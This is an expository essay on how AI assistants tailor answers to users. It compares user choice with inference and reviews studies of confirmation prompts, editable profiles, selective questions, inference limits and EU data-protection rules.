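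A user's choice of perspective doesn't permit an assistant to give her false answers. If she knows an answer is false, as when she asks for a speech by a character in a play, she isn't relying on it for information. If she doesn't know, she hasn't agreed to be misinformed just by choosing a perspective. Her vote also affects other people, who haven't agreed to her being misinformed.

Inference offers no better justification for an inaccurate answer. If an assistant correctly infers that a user believes something false, it has a reason to start its explanation from that belief, but not to repeat the error. The flat-earther in Jin and colleagues' test needed an accurate answer about vaccines even if the model had correctly guessed his opinion of them.

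An answer can also mislead without containing a false statement, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) points out. A user who asks for the case against restricting care has agreed to hear one side. If that case leaves out the stricter European guidelines, she may still conclude that the medical question is more settled than it is. The assistant can include the guidelines and explain how opponents of restrictions respond to them.

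## How can choice and inference be combined?

An assistant can draw inferences about a user and still give her some control over them. Monteiro and colleagues found that people want this control at different points. Some would prevent an inference from being made, while others would correct it or limit who can use it.

### Propose and confirm

An assistant can propose a change based on what it has inferred and wait for approval. For example, it might ask a newly diagnosed patient whether she wants it to leave out the statistics, and keep them in unless she agrees. She knows what the assistant is doing, and a wrong guess has no effect if she ignores the question.

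*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach with MyScholarQA, a tool that writes reports on scientific literature. The user selects papers, and a model infers what she knows, how she works and what she believes, citing passages from the papers as support. When she asks a question, the model proposes changes to the report, such as adding a section on metrics. She can edit or switch off any inference or proposal, and the finished report highlights the passages that her choices affected.

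Twenty-one researchers tried the tool and found 73% of its profiles, proposals and reports satisfactory. They also found nine kinds of flaw that automated judges had missed, including profiles that overstated the researchers' expertise and proposals that drifted from the question. In tests with simulated users, the automated judges preferred tailored proposals to generic ones more than 90% of the time, but the five people in a pilot study liked both kinds about equally. When GPT-4.1 wrote the proposals, 16% of the tailored ones conflicted with the question, compared with 6.5% of the generic ones.

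Asking the user for confirmation can catch mistakes that automated testing would miss, but only if the user recognizes them. A novice might approve a proposal to skip definitions of basic terms without realizing that she won't understand the result. Asking the user to check a list also makes more sense before a long report than before a two-line answer.

### An inferred default with a visible override

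An assistant can instead act on its guess immediately, tell the user it has done so, and offer an alternative. Then only users who disagree have to do anything.

*Living Dashboards* (2026), which is about chart dashboards rather than chatbots, suggests a way to decide which changes need approval. The system can resize a chart by itself but has to ask before adding or removing one. It explains each change with a note such as "enlarged because you used this view 12 times this week", and the user can undo the change or pin the chart. By the same logic, an assistant could switch to plainer words without asking but would need the patient's agreement to leave out her risk of stroke.

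In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that users may need an override even when the assistant is right about them. They recruited 16 users of a business data platform to answer two sets of eight certification questions, with ten minutes for each set. Participants had an ordinary assistant for one set and, for the other, a version that gave novices step-by-step explanations and experts short, technical answers. This version relied on the job and experience participants reported, and they could not adjust it. Three experts never used the assistant, which left 13 people to analyze.

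On questions where they used the assistant, participants averaged 58.1% with the ordinary version and 62.0% with the tailored one. Novices improved from 49.2% to 56.0% and experts from 68.3% to 74.2%, but intermediate users fell from 56.3% to 51.3%. With only four or five people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Participants rated the tailored answers as slightly more helpful but harder to understand, and found the task more mentally demanding. Li and colleagues suspect that novices didn't have time to read the longer explanations. When four of the novices later compared answers with no time limit, they found the tailored one more helpful in 79% of comparisons. They were still novices, so a better estimate of their expertise would not have helped them during the exam, but a button for shorter answers would have.

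A system that inferred expertise from the length and jargon of participants' questions could have made things worse by mistaking novices for experts and giving them the answers they were least able to follow. In earlier queries on the platform, experts had written longer sentences and used more jargon than intermediate users. During the exam, however, novices wrote the longest queries and used the most jargon, apparently because they often copied the wording of the exam questions.

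An override can't help someone who doesn't notice it, so a user's silence is weak evidence that the guess suited her.

### An editable profile

A profile lets the user see and correct several inferences at once. The memory pages in current assistants do this for stored notes, but they don't show what a model infers from a message while answering it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) describes an early prototype that showed these inferences.

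The prototype, TalkTuner, used probes to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of an open model. A dashboard beside the chat showed the estimates and updated them during the conversation. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), even "Hi, how are you?" might move the age estimate from child to adolescent or adult, and mentioning a transistor radio might move it to older adult. If the user pinned a different value, the system adjusted the model's activations to match, which changed the model's later answers.

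Nineteen people tried the dashboard. After six turns of conversation, its estimates were 78% accurate on average, though less accurate for women. Participants liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control.

With this dashboard, the patient who made two spelling mistakes could have seen and corrected the estimate of her education. But she would have had to choose a level of schooling rather than ask for the extra detail she wanted. The display could also have misled her, because a probe can detect a trait in the activations even if that trait had no effect on the answer.

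Few researchers have followed this example. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven tools for looking inside models, only three of which are for ordinary users. Of these, only TalkTuner shows what the model represents about the user, while the other two predict how a chatbot will behave. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested one of these two with 80 people designing their own chatbots. Those who saw the predictions wrote an average of 1.64 different sets of instructions, compared with 1.58 for those who did not, so the display made no clear difference to how much they revised.

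Huang and colleagues propose a more ambitious tool called Latent Mirror, which nobody has built. Suppose a user wonders why her assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and short walks. The tool might show that the assistant inferred a chronic illness from a symptom she mentioned once. She could then suppress the inference and see how the answers change. Huang and colleagues warn that current methods of adjusting activations don't work reliably in new situations and can have side effects. A profile this detailed could also help companies target her with advertising.

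Written profiles are easier to build and can hold things that behavior does not reveal. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), three people reviewed profiles of how they liked a tool to ask them questions and broadly agreed with the profiles. But one wanted more questions because it was unclear whether the system was searching the internet. Another acted on only about half of the system's prompts but still found them reassuring. A system that relied only on her clicks might have removed some of those prompts.

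*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends letting users limit each memory to a purpose. For example, a user could keep what she said about a conflict at work out of other conversations, but let the assistant use her working hours when giving advice about sleep. This would give her some of the control over self-presentation that Rachels and Marmor thought people need. But she would have to maintain the profile, and few ChatGPT users manage even their saved memories by hand.

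### A question asked only when uncertainty matters

An assistant can save users effort by guessing most of the time and asking only when a mistake would matter. Let *p* be the chance that its guess is wrong, *L* the harm of acting on a wrong guess and *c* the effort of answering a question. If the user can answer correctly, asking is worthwhile when

pL > c

Suppose answering a question takes the user 1 unit of effort. An assistant might have a 40% chance of being wrong about whether a user likes bullet points, but if a mistake does only 1 unit of harm, asking would prevent just 0.4 units on average, which is less than the effort of answering. If a patient asks about taking ibuprofen, there might be only a 5% chance that she also takes a blood thinner. But the combination can cause serious bleeding, so a mistake might do 100 units of harm. Asking would then prevent 5 units on average, so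 the assistant should ask about the blood thinner, even though it is less uncertain about that than about the bullet points.

*Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested selective questions about privacy in an experiment with 450 people. Participants first supplied personal information and marked some of it as private. An AI agent then wrote messages on their behalf in a simulated work meeting or a family discussion about a trip. Depending on the condition, the agent used all of this information, left out the private facts, or had no personal information. The experiment also varied whether the agent asked for approval before every message, only when a detector flagged sensitive content, or never.

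The table compares five versions of an agent to one that used the private facts and asked about every message. The figures are estimated differences on seven-point scales.

| Private facts | When the agent asked | Privacy concern | Trust | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | Only when flagged | −0.79 | +0.49 | +0.67 |
| Used | Never | −0.23 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Left out | Every time | −1.39 | +0.88 | +1.10 |
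| Left out | Only when flagged | −1.45 | +0.65 | +0.73 |
| Left out | Never | −1.75 | +0.86 | +1.01 |

When the agent used private facts, people were less concerned and more trusting if it asked for approval selectively rather than every time. They were also more willing to use it, but that difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues think selective requests made people feel more in control. Perhaps selective requests show people where to look, which is lost when they have to approve every message. When the agent left out private facts, asking selectively had little further benefit.

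These results depend on a detector that worked reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues replaced 14 participants because of its errors, including 11 for whom it had missed private information and never given a correct warning, so everyone who remained in the selective group had seen it catch at least one real disclosure. Also, the experiment was about what an agent tells other people, and users might react differently to being asked how an assistant should respond to them.

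### A list of traits the assistant may not infer or use

A user could also set limits in advance, for example by telling an assistant never to guess her religion or schooling. This is the strongest protection for someone who objects to the inference itself and would not be reassured by seeing it on a dashboard.

The experiment gives some support to such limits. When the agent left out the facts that participants had marked as private, their concern fell by 1.39 points and their willingness to use it rose by 1.10. But Zhang and colleagues enforced this limit by withholding those facts from the agent. A provider can't do the same for an inferred trait, because the clues are in messages that the model has to read.

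A provider can easily promise not to store a note about a user's schooling, but guaranteeing that her spelling won't affect a reply is much harder. Yan and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore demographics may do little, and that removing a trait's influence from the model's activations often affects other things too. A setting should therefore distinguish between traits the assistant will not record and traits it will try not to use.

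Users also have trouble predicting what they need to forbid. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 people short texts and asked which of eight attributes, such as age, income and occupation, a model could infer from each. Participants did only a little better than chance, and nearly half expressed concern once they learned the answer. A checklist of traits would probably help users more than an empty text box, but they might still not realize that forbidding an assistant to guess their income does not stop it from using their neighborhood.

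If a patient doesn't allow an assistant to guess her age, the assistant can still ask her age when she wants to know her risk of stroke, and use it only to answer that question.

### Warning users before they send a message

Dash and colleagues designed Attribution Shield, a tool that checks messages before they reach the assistant. It uses a language model, trained or prompted to imitate ChatGPT's memory, to predict what ChatGPT might record. The tool can then warn the user about sensitive inferences and suggest a different wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" With the new wording, the user asks for much the same information without saying that they smoke.

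In a test with about 36 real queries, GPT-4o rated 94% to 100% of the rewordings, depending on the method, as revealing less about the user. Two of the researchers checked them and largely agreed. They also judged that the answers were still as useful in 87% to 91% of cases. The privacy ratings only compared each rewording with the original, so a rewording could pass and still reveal personal information. No users tried the tool, and the people who had sent the queries did not judge whether the new answers met their needs.

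People need help rewording text to prevent inferences. In a study by Wang and colleagues, participants who tried this succeeded only 28% of the time. Most paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy. Making the text more general or ambiguous worked better. ChatGPT was more successful than the participants, but users who ask it for help have to tell it what they want to hide.

Attribution Shield avoids this problem only if the user trusts whoever runs it. Dash and colleagues ran their models on their own institute's servers. The tool also makes users responsible for preventing inferences that a company could choose not to record. And sometimes the question depends on the personal detail. A patient can ask in general terms how blood thinners work, but she needs to mention her other medicines to find out whether a drug is safe for her.

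### When a correct preference is the wrong one to use

A user can confirm an inference or write her own profile and still get a bad answer, because a preference that is true of her may not apply to her request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help her sleep. An assistant that recommends fast songs because she likes them has misunderstood what she wants.

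Feng and colleagues built RPEval, a test in which a model receives a preference and a request and decides whether to ignore the preference, take it into account or let it determine the answer. When the right choice was to ignore it, people were correct 86% of the time. GPT-5 was correct 12% of the time, GPT-4.1 28% and DeepSeek-V3 38%, even though their instructions were to consider whether the preference applied. The task was harder when a request came with several preferences. People judged all of them correctly 73% of the time, and no model did so more than 6% of the time.

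Newer models can make this judgment fairly well when it is their only task. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, asked open models only whether to apply or suppress each preference. On one benchmark, Gemma-4-31B identified 99% of the preferences it should suppress. When it answered the same requests, it used those preferences anyway, scoring 9.44 out of 10 for how strongly they showed in its answers.

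Jang and colleagues explain this as a bias toward applying preferences. They calculate a score for each one,

s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each label. If *s* is above zero, the model favors applying the preference. Telling the model that it will also have to answer the request raises the scores, but it can still distinguish the preferences that fit from those that don't. Suppose one that fits has a score of 2 and one that doesn't has a score of −1. If both rise by 1.5, they become 3.5 and 0.5, and the model applies both. Subtracting 1.5 would correct the mistake. In the experiments, subtracting a single number estimated from separate examples reduced unwanted personalization while largely preserving the useful kind.

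Feng and colleagues take a different approach, which is to consider why the user phrased her request as she did. If *i* is what she wants, *m* her stored preferences and *q* her request, then

P(i | m, q) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

Suppose a user's history suggests a 70% chance that she wants rhythmic music and a 30% chance that she wants something quiet, and she then asks for something to help her sleep. The chance of her making that request might be only 1% if she wanted rhythmic music, compared with 20% if she wanted something quiet. Multiplying the chances gives 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 for rhythmic music and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for quiet music, so the chance that she wants rhythmic music drops to about 10%. A method based on this reasoning fixed nearly 80% of the bad cases that Feng and colleagues had collected from a commercial assistant.

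An assistant can misapply a preference even when the user has stated it explicitly. Jang and colleagues tested both stated preferences and ones only implicit in earlier conversations. On RPEval, all six model setups misapplied the stated ones more strongly. They also tended to make better use of stated preferences that did fit, perhaps because an explicit statement has more influence in either case. A user who asks for short answers could therefore get a short answer when she needs a full list of side effects.

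### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate a person, for example by predicting her health, interests or behavior. The definition covers chatbots that do this. A company needs a legal basis for profiling and must tell people how it uses their data. People can obtain a copy of their data, as the participants in Dash and colleagues' study did, and have errors corrected. They can also object to profiling that a company justifies by its "legitimate interests". Data about health, religion or political opinions has extra protection, and companies often need explicit consent to use it.

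The regulation does not generally require a company to offer a version of its service without profiling. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. This requirement applies only to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has formally designated.

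This rule does not cover chatbots as such. It could apply to one if the Commission designated the service, or its search function, and the feature counted as a recommender system. Personalized product suggestions would fit that description more easily than a simplified explanation of a heart condition.

### Choosing a ground for each case

Suspected distress is the hardest case to leave to user choice. Someone in crisis is unlikely to open a settings page, so an assistant that waited for her to choose might fail her when she most needed help. The assistant can instead respond to what she has written by asking whether she is safe. If it has misread her, she can easily say so. But if it stores a note that she is depressed, one bad night could affect the answers she gets for months.

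An assistant usually has time to ask about a user's medical history. The user knows things that the assistant could only guess, and a wrong guess could lead to dangerous advice.

| Case | Best ground for tailoring | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling variant, such as "colour" | Silent inference within the conversation | It helps the assistant interpret the request, and the user can easily see and correct a mistake |
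| Reading level | An inferred default based on the request, with a visible offer of the full version | The user may not know how much detail she wants until she sees it, and may not realize that a fuller answer exists |
| Tone | A setting or stated preference, which the assistant relaxes when it does not suit the request | She knows what she likes and gains nothing by misstating it |
| Suspected distress | Inference from the current message, followed by an open question and no stored label | Waiting for her to choose could be dangerous, while a mistaken question does little harm |
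| Medical history | What the user states, stored only if she opts in and used only for purposes she accepts | A wrong guess could affect her treatment, and she may not want the information to appear in other conversations |
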